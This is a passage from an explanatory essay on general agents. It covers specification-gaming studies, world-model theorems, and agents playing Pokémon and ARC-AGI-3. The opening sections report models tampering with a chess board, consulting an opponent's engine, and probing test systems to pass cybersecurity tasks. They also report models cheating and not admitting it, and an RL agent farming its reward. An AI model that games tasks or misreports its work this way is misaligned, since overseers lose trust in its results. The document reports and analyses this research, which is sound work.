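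Palisade's researchers answer that chess has well-defined rules, that the models know them, and that most models did not tamper under the same instructions. The last point is the most persuasive, since five of the seven models never tried to tamper without a hint. It isn't conclusive, though, because those five may have read the instructions differently, or the idea may not have occurred to them.

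The models were almost certain to lose an honest game, so the results are weak evidence about tasks that a model can do honestly, and the percentages are not rates for ordinary work. Palisade wanted to know what models do when they meet an obstacle, which a beatable opponent would not have been, and the models still had the option of playing on and losing.

The study covered few models and one artificial situation. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) classes it among tests in a single toy setting. Palisade largely concedes this, and has since written that behavioral research mostly produces existence proofs, which show that a model can behave in some way under some conditions but not when or why it will. The study is enough to show that a narrow goal can lead an agent to act outside the game, but not to predict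 how often agents will do similar things in daily use.

### A broader goal or a wider domain

The models that tampered may have had a broader goal than a chess program, to win by any means, or they may have had the same goal and more ways to reach it. A single game can't distinguish these explanations. Neither can a test that allows only legal moves, because either kind of model would then just play chess.

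The explanations lead to different predictions when someone forbids or removes one way of winning. A model set on winning by any means should try to get around the restriction or find another way to win, while a model that takes its goal from its instructions should treat the restriction as part of the goal, keep playing and probably lose.

The closest thing to this test comes from 2026 experiments on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using a task designed by Goodhart Labs. The agent plays White against Stockfish and is told that the game evaluates its ability to play chess. Only a win scores. The agent can also find a service on the same computer that recommends moves. The shortcut is to consult the opponent's engine, which the instructions do not forbid. Consulting the engine is milder than rewriting the board and closer to obtaining a resource.

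Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated the task and then changed its wording. *Astra Chess Reward Hacking*, a small pilot by echohive on a consultancy's website, kept the wording but ran Astra in different agent software. It ran Astra with and without a 95-word agreement about honesty and integrity that did not mention chess engines.

| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Wording | Games in which it used the engine |
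|---|---|---|
| Goodhart Labs | Original: "your ability" | 18 of 20 |
| Hoang | Original | 20 of 20 |
| Hoang | Original plus a paragraph defining "your own ability" | 0 of 5 |
| Hoang | "Your own reasoning" in place of "your ability" | 1 of 10 |
| Hoang | Original plus the definition "Your own knowledge" | 3 of 10 |
| echohive | Original, in different agent software | 3 of 10 |
| echohive | The same, with the honesty agreement | 0 of 10 |

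With the original wording, Astra won 19 of Hoang's 20 games and drew the other. With "your own reasoning", it won one game and lost nine. Hoang found the short phrases by trying 41 versions of the prompt three times each, then tested the five most promising in ten new games each, so the low rates are not just luck from the first trials. The effect of the honesty agreement is much less certain. If three of echohive's twenty agents were going to use the engine whatever the prompt, chance alone would put all three in the group without the agreement about one time in ten.

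Hoang's results count against a fixed drive to win by any means, since changing a few words led Astra to accept defeat in nearly every game. They also show that a wider domain does not fully explain its behavior, because the engine was equally available under both wordings and Astra presumably had the same knowledge of computers in every game. The difference was in how it interpreted the goal. Astra seems to take its goal from the instructions and to fill any gaps in whichever way produces a win.

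Hoang's explanation is that "your ability" is ambiguous for a model whose training included using tools. That may be so, but Astra never mentioned the engine in its final reports on the twenty original games, which is a little odd if it thought the engine was fair to use. By contrast, one of echohive's agents announced that it would consult Stockfish, made 63 searches and won. Brendan Long, a reader of Hoang's post, makes the more practical objection that an experimenter can try every phrasing and see which works, but a user has to know before asking that the agent will do what they meant.

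Some other models ignore explicit prohibitions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a test of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under an anti-cheating prompt than without one. The cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the systems that ran the test. A model trying to pass by any means would switch in this way, but the same shift would appear if the ban reduced web searches more than probing.

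Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found evidence of a general tendency to seek high scores. One of their eight settings is a multiple-choice test in which the model learns that a particular wrong answer will earn the most points. This was among the settings that models gamed most, even though they could only pick an answer. Specification gaming therefore doesn't require an open environment, but a wide interface adds more ways to do it, some of which affect things outside the task.

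They also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning. All four gamed their tasks more often after it, by 32% to 170%. On average, the rate rose by 301% in coding tasks and 43% in the others, perhaps because much of the training consisted of coding. Part of the rise came from greater competence, since the earlier versions made too little progress in some of the harder settings to exploit them. But the tendency to game tasks probably grew too, and it appeared in tasks very different from chess, such as customer service and sales. This is better evidence for a broader goal than the chess experiments provide, although instructions against it substantially reduced the gaming here too.

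### Whether newer models do it more

In Palisade's own setup, the rate rose from 37% for o1-preview to 88% for o3, but o1 and o3-mini, which came between them, scored zero. The tests of Astra can't extend that series because consulting an engine is different from tampering with a game. They show that a leading model of late 2026 still took a shortcut in nearly every game when the wording left room for it, and that the rate could fall to 30% in other agent software.

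Astra did something similar in StarCraft. Lane (2026), in *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft*, reports that Astra tried to gain an advantage by taking a human-written bot.

Outside games, the evidence from 2026 is mixed. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. In July, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If that holds up, the most likely cause is a change in how developers train the models, because newer models know no less about computers than older ones.

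## A theorem on what an agent must know to handle new goals

An agent that edits a chess file to win has to know roughly what its commands will do. Richens, Abel and colleagues prove a general version of this in *General agents contain world models* (2025). If an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals in some environment, an outsider can work out from its choices alone how that environment responds to each action. The agent must therefore have that information, whatever its design.

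Researchers have long debated whether an intelligent agent needs an internal model of the world. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent machine could keep looking at its surroundings instead of representing them internally. Developers have since built many *model-free* agents, which learn what to do without learning to predict what will happen, and some can handle a wide range of tasks. Those who think a model is necessary often cite the "good regulator theorem" of 1970 as proof that any good controller contains a model of what it controls. Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem proves much less, because its "model" could be a policy that takes the same action in every state.

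### Environments, goals and failure rates

The environment in the new theorem has finitely many states and at least two, but finitely many, actions. For each state and action, P gives the probability of each possible next state. A robot that pushes a sticky door, for example, might reach the next room 70% of the time and otherwise stay where it is. These probabilities never change, the agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. The last condition excludes environments where the agent can do permanent damage. It also excludes a single game of chess, because pawns never move backwards.

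In this setting, a world model is a set of estimates of all these probabilities. With accurate estimates, one could simulate anything the agent might do.

The simplest goals are to reach a particular state, or one of several, either at the next step or eventually. A goal may also specify an action to take in that state. Longer goals are sequences of n of these sub-goals in a fixed order, and n is the goal's *depth*. A goal can also include alternatives. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can deal with a broken machine either by completing a series of repair steps, each with the right result, or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault.

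The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, which chooses each action based on the goal and everything that has happened so far. For every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable, where δ is the agent's *failure rate*. If δ is 0.25 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 60% of the time. It doesn't matter how the agent learned or what goes on inside it.

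### How choices reveal probabilities

Suppose that pulling a lever sometimes opens a hatch, and an outsider wants to find out what the agent has learned about the odds. The outsider gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

- step left first, then pull the lever 25 times and have the hatch open at most 12 times
- step right first, then pull the lever 25 times and have the hatch open more than 12 times

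The agent may have to walk back to the lever after each pull, but a route always exists and there is no time limit, so success depends only on how the pulls turn out. The agent's first step rules out one of the alternatives, which shows which way it is betting.

The outsider then repeats the question with other thresholds. "At most 0 openings" is unlikely unless the hatch hardly ever opens, while "at most 25" is certain. At some threshold in between, the agent switches from stepping right to stepping left. A perfect agent switches at about the median number of openings, which is close to 25 × P. If the switch comes at 8, the outsider's estimate of P is 8/25, or 0.32. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but the error is limited because choosing a much less likely alternative would exceed the agent's failure rate. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome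 gives the whole world model.

Each pull accounts for two sub-goals, which are getting to the lever to pull it and obtaining the right result. The first step adds one more, so 25 pulls make a goal of depth 51. For agents that meet the δ limit, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ satisfies

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

These are some values of the bound:

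| True probability P | Depth n | Failure rate δ | Error at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 501 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 5,001 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0 | 0.02 |

In the top row, 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.5. Dividing by 50 gives 0.01, and the square root is 0.10. Raising δ from 0 to 0.5 increases the limit on the error by only about 40%. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one on goals 501 steps deep must still know the odds to within 0.10.

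The bound is conservative. With 25 pulls and P = 0.5, the binomial distribution implies that a perfect agent must switch at 12 or 13 openings, so the estimate is off by 0.02. With δ = 0.5, the agent can switch anywhere from 11 to 14, so the error is at most 0.06.

For rare events, though, even a small error can be larger than the probability itself. A perfect agent makes the same choices over 25 pulls whether P is 1% or zero, because "at most 0 openings" is the better bet in both cases. Its choices don't have to differ until 69 pulls, which is a depth of 139. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard of competence without knowing anything about rare disasters, unless its goals are long enough for those disasters to affect its choices.

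### Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes

At a depth of 1, the formula divides by zero and gives no limit on the error. Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem that no other method can do better. Even if an agent is perfect at goals that concern only the state right after its next action, its choices put no limit on any single probability.

If every button in a room does the same thing, for example, every choice is equally good, whatever the chance that pressing a button opens the door. The agent's choices are therefore as consistent with a 1% chance as with a 99% chance.

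This agent must still know, for any outcome it might be asked to bring about, which action makes that outcome most likely, but it doesn't need to know how likely. That knowledge is not enough when a goal has several steps. The agent then has to compare, for example, a short route that often fails with a long one that seldom does, so it needs to know the probabilities.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tried out the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most 5 states. Their agents learned from records of random wandering that ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps. The team trained ten agents on records of each length, and then used a simplified version of the procedure to recover a world model from each agent's choices. The average errors in the recovered probabilities were as follows:

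| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 1,000 | 0.137 | 0.108 | 0.104 |
| 5,000 | 0.082 | 0.048 | 0.044 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

At depth 600, twenty times as much experience cut the error by a factor of five. Asking the agents about deeper goals reduced it much less, especially beyond depth 50, so the error depended mainly on what the agents had learned. Agents with more experience could also handle deeper goals. The error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate stayed within 4%.

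That is the same rate of decline as in the theorem's bound, even though the agents did not satisfy its conditions. No matter how long they trained, they failed completely at some goals, which makes δ equal to 1 and the bound useless. The procedure still worked because the agents did well on average.

The agents in this test planned with a built-in, explicit world model. The procedure never used that model, so the experiment shows that an agent's choices can reveal its model. It does not show that an agent designed without a model will form one, so that claim depends on the proof.

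### Chance, hidden information and uneven skill

The original theorem assumes an agent that observes its whole environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

An agent can avoid learning the odds by tossing a coin whenever it faces an either-or goal, and it will still have at least half the best possible chance of success. The extended theorem therefore requires δ to be below 0.5, and its bounds are looser. With P = 0.5, a depth of 51 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most 0.21, compared with 0.11 for an agent that never randomizes.

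Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. A goal like "at most 12 openings out of 25" covers a huge number of possible sequences, but the outsider can instead give the agent a choice between two unbroken runs, such as three openings in a row or ten failures in a row. For agents that do not randomize, the error then falls in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than in the original theorem.

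The result for hidden information holds even for an agent that cannot tell any state from any other. Cifuentes explains that after its first step, such an agent can fulfil the goals in the proof by moving at random. It has unlimited time, so it will eventually pull the lever as often as it needs to, and it only has to get the bet at the start right. It can achieve a goal without seeing any sign that it has done so. The result depends on stating goals in terms of the true state of the world. If goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent might not need to know the true probabilities. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false.

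This exposes a weakness in the original theorem too. Its proof relies on goals that are bets on how often something will happen, and few people would choose such goals to test whether an assistant is flexible. Someone may be able to find any office in a building but have only a vague idea of how often each elevator breaks down. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that similarly handles practical goals well but these bets badly.

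How much this matters depends on the goals. Long practical tasks do involve choosing between routes that may fail, and an agent with badly mistaken odds will often choose wrongly. A real agent will also know some parts of its domain better than others. Because general agents do not perform equally well on all tasks, *World Models in Pieces* (2026) certifies the world model one transition at a time. Under this approach, good performance on goals that involve the lever is evidence of accurate knowledge about the lever, even if the agent does badly on other goals.

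### New surroundings require more knowledge than new goals

So far the environment has stayed the same and only the goals have changed. Richens and Everitt (2024) cover the opposite case in an earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They prove that an agent with a single goal must have learned a causal model of its environment if it can adapt to a large enough set of changes in that environment. The agent knows what has changed but cannot practise in the new conditions.

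The paper's example is a doctor who judges how ill patients are from their symptoms and history. The doctor moves to a ward where every patient has received the same drug, which cures some diseases and has side effects. Knowing which symptoms usually accompany which diseases is no longer enough, because the drug may have cured a disease but caused one of its symptoms. To judge well from the first day, the doctor has to know what the drug does to each disease and how the diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI would need the same knowledge to adapt equally well.

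When an agent's decisions fall slightly short of the best possible, the error in the recovered causal model grows in proportion to the shortfall. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions after such changes, and for other goals in the same environment.

Causal knowledge is more than the theorem about new goals requires. Suppose a warning light in a building is on exactly when a door is locked. An agent that has learned this can plan any route through the building without knowing whether the lock turns on the light or the light's circuit works the lock. But if someone unplugs the light, the agent needs to know which. Richens and colleagues use the same reasoning to conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than taking on new goals.

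The causal theorem applies only to agents that can cope with changes to every variable in their environment, and only to tasks such as diagnosis, where the decision doesn't alter the thing being judged. Richens and Everitt expected that others could relax the second restriction, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) lists a follow-up that does. The theorem also assumes that the set of variables stays the same. The changed ward still has the same diseases and symptoms, but an agent that enters an unfamiliar company's network may meet kinds of system it has never come across, and neither theorem describes how it would cope with them.

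Richens and Everitt also describe evidence that networks can form a model without being designed to. Researchers found a representation of the board inside a network trained only to predict legal moves in Othello. When they altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to match, even for boards unlike those in its training. A representation of the board is a large part of a model of how actions change the board, but not all of it.

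### Knowledge of one domain, or of many

The theorem only partly supports the generality link, the claim that flexible goal pursuit needs competence across many domains. It shows that an agent must know how an environment works to handle a wide range of new goals in it, but not that the agent must know about anything else. The agents in the experiment knew only an environment with 20 states. By the same reasoning, a system trained only on computer networks would need an accurate model of networks alone.

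However, the limits of knowledge about networks are hard to define. An agent that has to keep its access to a company's servers for a month must predict what the administrators will notice and how they will respond. If it rents processing power, it must predict what suppliers accept as payment. The wider the effects of its actions, the more its model has to include, so the theorem's reasoning suggests that an agent in an open environment needs a more general model. No one has proved this, because the theorem requires a finite list of states and fixed probabilities, and an open environment has neither.

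Knowing a domain also does not guarantee success in it. KataGo has the exact rules of Go and still loses its ring of stones. Richens and colleagues likewise allow that an agent may learn an accurate model and still fail because it plans badly. Supplying the missing facts would fix most of a small agent's failures only if the agent could use those facts, and the theorem does not establish that it can.

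### What the knowledge costs

The theorem does not include FLOP, so it does not by itself show that generality needs large training compute (the compute link). Richens and colleagues do conclude that training an agent to handle a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. They list difficulties such as limited data and the complexity and unpredictability of real systems, but they don't quantify the compute needed to overcome them, so their result can't be used to set a threshold for a compute cap. Evidence about how much compute a capable agent needs has to come from measurements of actual systems.

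The theorem does help identify what the required training compute depends on. One factor is the size of the domain. In the experiment, 10,000 steps gave an agent an average of 100 tries at each action in each state. An agent that had to learn every combination separately like this could not learn any realistic environment, but most environments have regularities that make learning easier. Chess has far too many positions to list, but its rules fit on a few pages. The relevant size is therefore how much the agent still has to learn after exploiting the regularities, which is close to what K measures in Legg and Hutter's formula.

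How much training an agent needs also depends on when it gets its knowledge. In the proof, the agent has to place its bet before it has pulled the lever, so it must already know the odds. An agent that may try the lever first can start with much less knowledge. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that in an unfamiliar environment, a record of past actions and results helps the agent work out how the environment behaves, even if the agent can see the environment's current state perfectly. Richens and colleagues expect some learning of this kind to be necessary wherever nobody can learn a good model beforehand. The speed of that learning is limited by how fast the agent can act and see the results.

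Language-model agents combine the two sources. Zhu observes that pretraining text contains many descriptions of actions and their consequences, so a system that learns to predict it may acquire an implicit model of the world. The agent can then fill in local details by listing the files on a particular computer or running a command to see what it does. A cap on training compute would limit what the agent knows at the start, but not what it finds out afterwards.

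### AdA: finding out the rules by experiment

DeepMind's AdA (Adaptive Agent) relies heavily on knowledge it gathers while acting. The Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, trained it in an extended version of XLand, the simulated world in which an earlier agent pursued goals such as holding a purple sphere. The extended version adds rules that transform objects. For example, when a black cube comes near a yellow sphere, both might vanish and a purple cube might appear. A task can hide some or all of its rules, so the agent has to discover them. The team estimates that there are more than 10^40 possible tasks.

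AdA gets several attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. It keeps its memory when the world resets after each attempt. Its network's weights stay fixed throughout, so it stores anything it learns about the task in that memory. During training it had between one and six attempts per task, which rewarded using the early ones to find out how things work.

AdA's final score improved with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 tasks that were not in its training. The team also tested AdA and people on 30 hand-designed tasks. AdA improved about as quickly as the people did, although some people reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. In one task, certain pairs of objects combine into something useful and a wrong pair disappears. AdA tried out combinations until it found one that worked, then repeated it more efficiently on later attempts.

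AdA therefore takes on new goals and works out new rules, but only within one family of worlds. Its failures reflect the limits of that family. Human players solved a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA did not, and such situations are extremely rare in XLand. In early tests, human demonstrations helped AdA remarkably on some tasks but could not make up for what its training tasks lacked. This is further evidence against the idea that a narrow agent mostly needs someone to supply the missing facts.

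AdA's interface also limits it. AdA sees a small image of its surroundings, receives its goal as six numbers, and can take in descriptions of up to 16 rules. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the methods that led to AdA, notes that AdA assumes observations of the same size in every task. Like AlphaZero, AdA cannot receive a request that doesn't fit its format.

AdA's training took little compute by current standards. The single-agent version ran on 64 of Google's third-generation TPUs for about five weeks. Even if each chip had performed a quadrillion operations a second continuously, which is more than it can do, the total would be about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1/500 of 10^26 FLOP. Within a bounded family of worlds, then, an agent can learn to pursue new goals under unfamiliar rules with far less training compute than a leading language model uses. Greater breadth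 within that family did require more compute. Larger networks adapted to a wider range of tasks, and agents did better when they trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks than on one of 200 million. But the largest network was not always the best use of a given amount of compute.

DeepMind's later work draws on knowledge from outside the simulated world. AdA's training began with an untrained network, while the agent in *SIMA 2* starts from Gemini. Gemini can also invent practice tasks in a new game and score the agent's attempts, which lets the agent teach itself new skills. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced a system that generates interactive worlds in real time, with sound and physics, and uses Gemini models to steer them. Such a generator is a learned world model, and it is not limited to the objects and rules that XLand's programmers chose.

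SIMA 2's wider range is consistent with a link between flexibility and training compute, because much of its knowledge comes from a general model that took a lot of compute to train. The comparison with AdA is loose, though, since the two agents played in different worlds. DeepMind also changed both the source of the knowledge and the amount of compute, so we can't tell from this comparison how much compute the wider range required.

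## The same video games played by small networks and by language models

A few video games allow a closer comparison than AdA and SIMA 2 do, because both small networks and language models have played them. The best known is *Pokémon Red*, a 1996 game for Nintendo's Game Boy. The player explores a large map, catches and trains creatures, and must beat eight gym leaders, who each award a badge, before facing a final group of champions. *Pokémon Blue* is almost the same game, and *FireRed* is a later remake.

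### Small networks with years of practice

In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to play roughly the first fifth of the game, up to the end of Cerulean City, where the second gym is. The network has about 2 million parameters, or 4 million in a version with memory. It receives the last three screens, shrunk and in grayscale, and presses one of seven buttons.

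An agent that starts with random button presses would practically never finish the game, so a reward for finishing would teach it nothing. The researchers rewarded signs of progress instead:

- 2 points for each event, such as beating a trainer or completing a step in a quest
- 0.005 points for each new square of the map
- up to 2.5 points for restoring a creature's health
- half a point for each level the creatures gain, falling to an eighth of a point once their levels add up to 22

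The agent had other help. It skipped the opening errand and began with Squirtle, a creature with an advantage over the first gym leader. It could also see which squares it had visited and which story events it had completed.

Training ran 32 copies of the game at once for about 36 hours. At the speed the team measured for a single copy, that is about 1.6 billion button presses, or 20 years of play at the console's normal pace. Both figures are probably too high, because the games pause while the network learns. An earlier agent by Peter Whidden, one of the co-authors, played for more than 50,000 hours (almost six years), according to HyScaler's *AI Excels at Learning Pokémon Red in 50,000 Hours*.

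The table compares the standard agent and the version with memory with 30 games by skilled human players.

| Milestone | Humans | Standard agent | Agent with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the first gym leader | 100% | 99% | 76% |
| Reach Cerulean City | 100% | 85% | 49% |
| Beat the second gym leader | 100% | 27% | 21% |
| Complete the quest at Bill's house | 100% | 11% | 48% |
| Finish Cerulean City | 100% | 0% | 21% |

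Small changes to the reward had large effects. Without the points for new squares, the agent hardly left its starting area. With ten times as many, it explored constantly and rarely beat the first gym leader. The agent could press only seven buttons, but it still engaged in specification gaming when it began with a different creature, Bulbasaur. It learned to prolong fights with wild Zubats almost forever, because each side kept draining health from the other and every recovery earned points. It healed 399 times per game on average, compared with 23 for the human players, and never reached Cerulean City.

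The agent also planned poorly over long stretches. It consistently chose Charmander as its starting creature, which is a poor choice against the first gym leader but takes one fewer button press to reach than Squirtle. Its training discounted later rewards so heavily that those more than 333 presses away counted for little, and beating that gym leader takes over 3,000 presses.

No version of the agent got past the tree that blocks the third gym. To remove it, the player has to find an item, use it to teach a suitable creature the move Cut, and select that move from a menu while facing the tree. Nothing earlier in the game requires any of these steps. Pleines and colleagues think the agent would need an additional reward to learn them.

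David Rubinstein, another of the co-authors, worked with a separate team that did finish the game. *Beating Pokemon Red with RL and <10M Parameters* (2025) announced the result, and the team's documentation, *RL Algorithm and Policy*, reports that the network has about 5 million parameters and a memory of at most about 1,000 steps. This is strong evidence that playing a long and varied game does not require a large network. But a reader of the announcement objected that the rewards for some critical areas seemed to encode knowledge of the game, which would mean the designers had worked out part of the route for the agent.

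Such training is still hard to get right. In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) set their agents the more modest target of leaving the player's house, finding tall grass and winning the first battle. They had to add mechanisms to stop the agents from walking in loops or opening menus over and over.

### Language models that had never practiced

A language model needs software, called a *harness*, that shows it the game and carries out the moves it chooses. Harnesses differ a lot in how much they help the model, so the results below are not strictly comparable.

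| Model | Progress | Help from the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | Stalled in the starting town | Unclear |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Third badge in *Red* | Text from the game's memory, navigation tool |
| Gemini, 2025 | Finished *Blue* | Extensive |
| Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025 | Stuck in a later maze in *Red* at 48,000 steps | Moderate |
| A later Claude, by May 2026 | Finished *Red* | Moderate, with some aids removed |
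| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Finished *FireRed* | Screenshots only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, by July 2026 | Finished *FireRed* | Unclear |

Anthropic streamed the first public run live, and Futurism covered it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took roughly 35,000 actions to reach the area of the third gym, according to *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*. In the study by Pleines and colleagues, skilled players needed about 17,000 presses to finish Cerulean City, the stage just before it, and the small agent with memory needed about 47,000 when it succeeded. One of Claude's actions may include several presses, so the counts show only that the two kinds of agent were in the same range during a single game. The small agent had already practiced for the equivalent of years, while Claude had never trained on the game.

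The models improved slowly over the stream's later history. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* argues that this stream was the best test of the models themselves, because similar projects gave other models much more help. The harness also provided less help over time. A reader's comment on *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* lists aids that Anthropic had removed by the time Claude won, including a second copy of Claude that regularly checked the first one's decisions, hints for reading the screen, and general advice. *On getting unstuck* describes Claude gradually getting better at remembering, navigating and dropping plans that weren't working, with no sudden breakthrough. Some of the improvement came from tools, such as one for saving screenshots for later. The same essay attributes Gemini's earlier win to good software.

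Fable 5's run is the most impressive because its harness gave it so little help. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Anthropic's description of it as a "minimal, vision-only harness". Earlier frontier models had failed almost completely under similar conditions. The best of them completed 0.48% of the games in VideoGameBench, which supplies only screenshots and requires play in real time.

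The two kinds of agent differ enormously in training compute. Pleines's agent trained for 36 hours, which even on a chip performing a quadrillion operations a second would come to only 1.3 × 10^20 operations, and the true total for such a small network is probably far lower. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, which is older than any model in the table, is about 160,000 times that upper bound. A reader commenting under LightMachine's *Claude Plays Pokémon* put Claude 3.7 Sonnet just below 10^26 FLOP, which would be almost a million times the bound, but this figure is informal. The language model's training compute also produced all its other abilities, whereas the small network learned only one game.

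### Both kinds of agent had hints

Language models have an advantage at *Pokémon* because the web is full of guides to it. Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* reports that Claude could name each gym leader and give the order in which to fight them. A small network has to discover that Cut removes the tree that stopped every one of Pleines's agents. A language model trained on descriptions of Cut doesn't, so for it the tree is mostly a problem of memory and navigation.

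However, knowledge from guides can't explain most of the progress since 2025, because Claude 3.5 was presumably trained on text about the game too, and it never left the first town. The models that later finished the game needed to read the screen accurately and keep track of what they had already tried.

The small networks also relied on prior knowledge of the game. Rewards for story events, the list of completed events and the choice of Squirtle all reflect what their designers knew about it. Comparing the two kinds of agent on *Pokémon* therefore means comparing one that has read about the game with one whose designers have played it. Testing either agent in an unfamiliar domain requires a game that neither the agents nor their designers know.

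### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of such games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), traces the series to a 2019 proposal to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not by how well it performs particular tasks. The games avoid words and cultural symbols as far as possible and rely on basic notions such as objects and simple geometry.

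*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a player receives a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and a list of legal actions. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, and gets no reward along the way for getting closer to it. The player has to try actions, watch what changes, and work out what counts as winning. Later levels combine the same mechanisms in harder ways.

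One of the games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player has to find out which shape the controls move and where it can go, then what happens when it meets a guard and how the patrols move. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra handled the game when it could also write programs. Astra wrote a program to find routes through the maze, added the rules for combat, and then modeled the patrols. It used another program to compare the first program's predictions with what appeared on the screen. Astra was building the kind of world model that Richens and colleagues' theorem requires of a general agent, but it did so while it played.

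The scoring compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number taken by people new to the game. According to *VISTA* (2026), the organizers tested 486 members of the public, with ten new players for each game. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Later levels carry more weight, and the penalty for extra actions is quadratic, according to *Schema* (2026), a paper on Zeng and colleagues' system. If the baseline is 40 actions, an agent that takes 80 gets about a quarter of the credit. To score 100%, an agent must complete every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline.

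The score is demanding for people too. About half of those who finished a level took more actions than the median, and the baseline excludes anyone who gave up. A typical person would therefore score below 100%, even though people can solve every game.

The organizers publish only 25 of the games, to keep developers from preparing for specific ones. They use 55 others for official tests of models and another 55 for a competition.

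### The 2025 preview

A small learning agent, StochasticGoose from the company Tufa Labs, won the first contest. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* lists its score as 12.58%, with 18 levels completed in three hidden games, compared with 13 for the runner-up. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes StochasticGoose as reinforcement learning with a convolutional network, the type of network that KataGo uses, and calls it the top AI system in the preview.

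StochasticGoose explored by trying many actions and concentrating on those that changed the screen. The contest's rules suited this approach. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that the contest ranked entries by levels completed, used the number of actions only to break ties, and allowed up to 96,000 steps per game. Each game had eight to ten levels, so StochasticGoose finished at least 60% of the levels.

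For the 2026 version, the organizers made efficiency part of the score, and the method's scores fell sharply. A small network could still solve an unfamiliar game through trial and error, but it needed far more attempts than a person. Whether that matters outside games depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. A program can fail thousands of times in a simulator without harm, but on a company's network someone may notice the first few failures.

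### From under 1% to 100%

Language models did very badly at the launch in March 2026. Their scores then rose within months:

| Model, 2026 | Standard harness | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, March | 0.51% | 0.51% |
| GPT-5.5, May | 0.43% | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.78% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.16% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
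| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

The May score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the best scores since July are in ARC Prize's *Results*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest scores for the standard harness.

The two columns differ because of what each model can remember. The standard harness keeps only the notes a model chooses to write down. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official setup discarded Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI was puzzled that a model that had finished *FireRed* and solved open problems in mathematics scored so low on small puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score tripled when the software kept this reasoning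 and summarized long histories instead of cutting them off.

ARC Prize had a reasonable argument for the plain setup, since models are easier to compare when every company uses the same minimal interface. It now reports both scores. The higher score seems more relevant for judging what an agent can do in an unfamiliar domain, because developers can use these settings in real products and the human players also kept their memories between moves.

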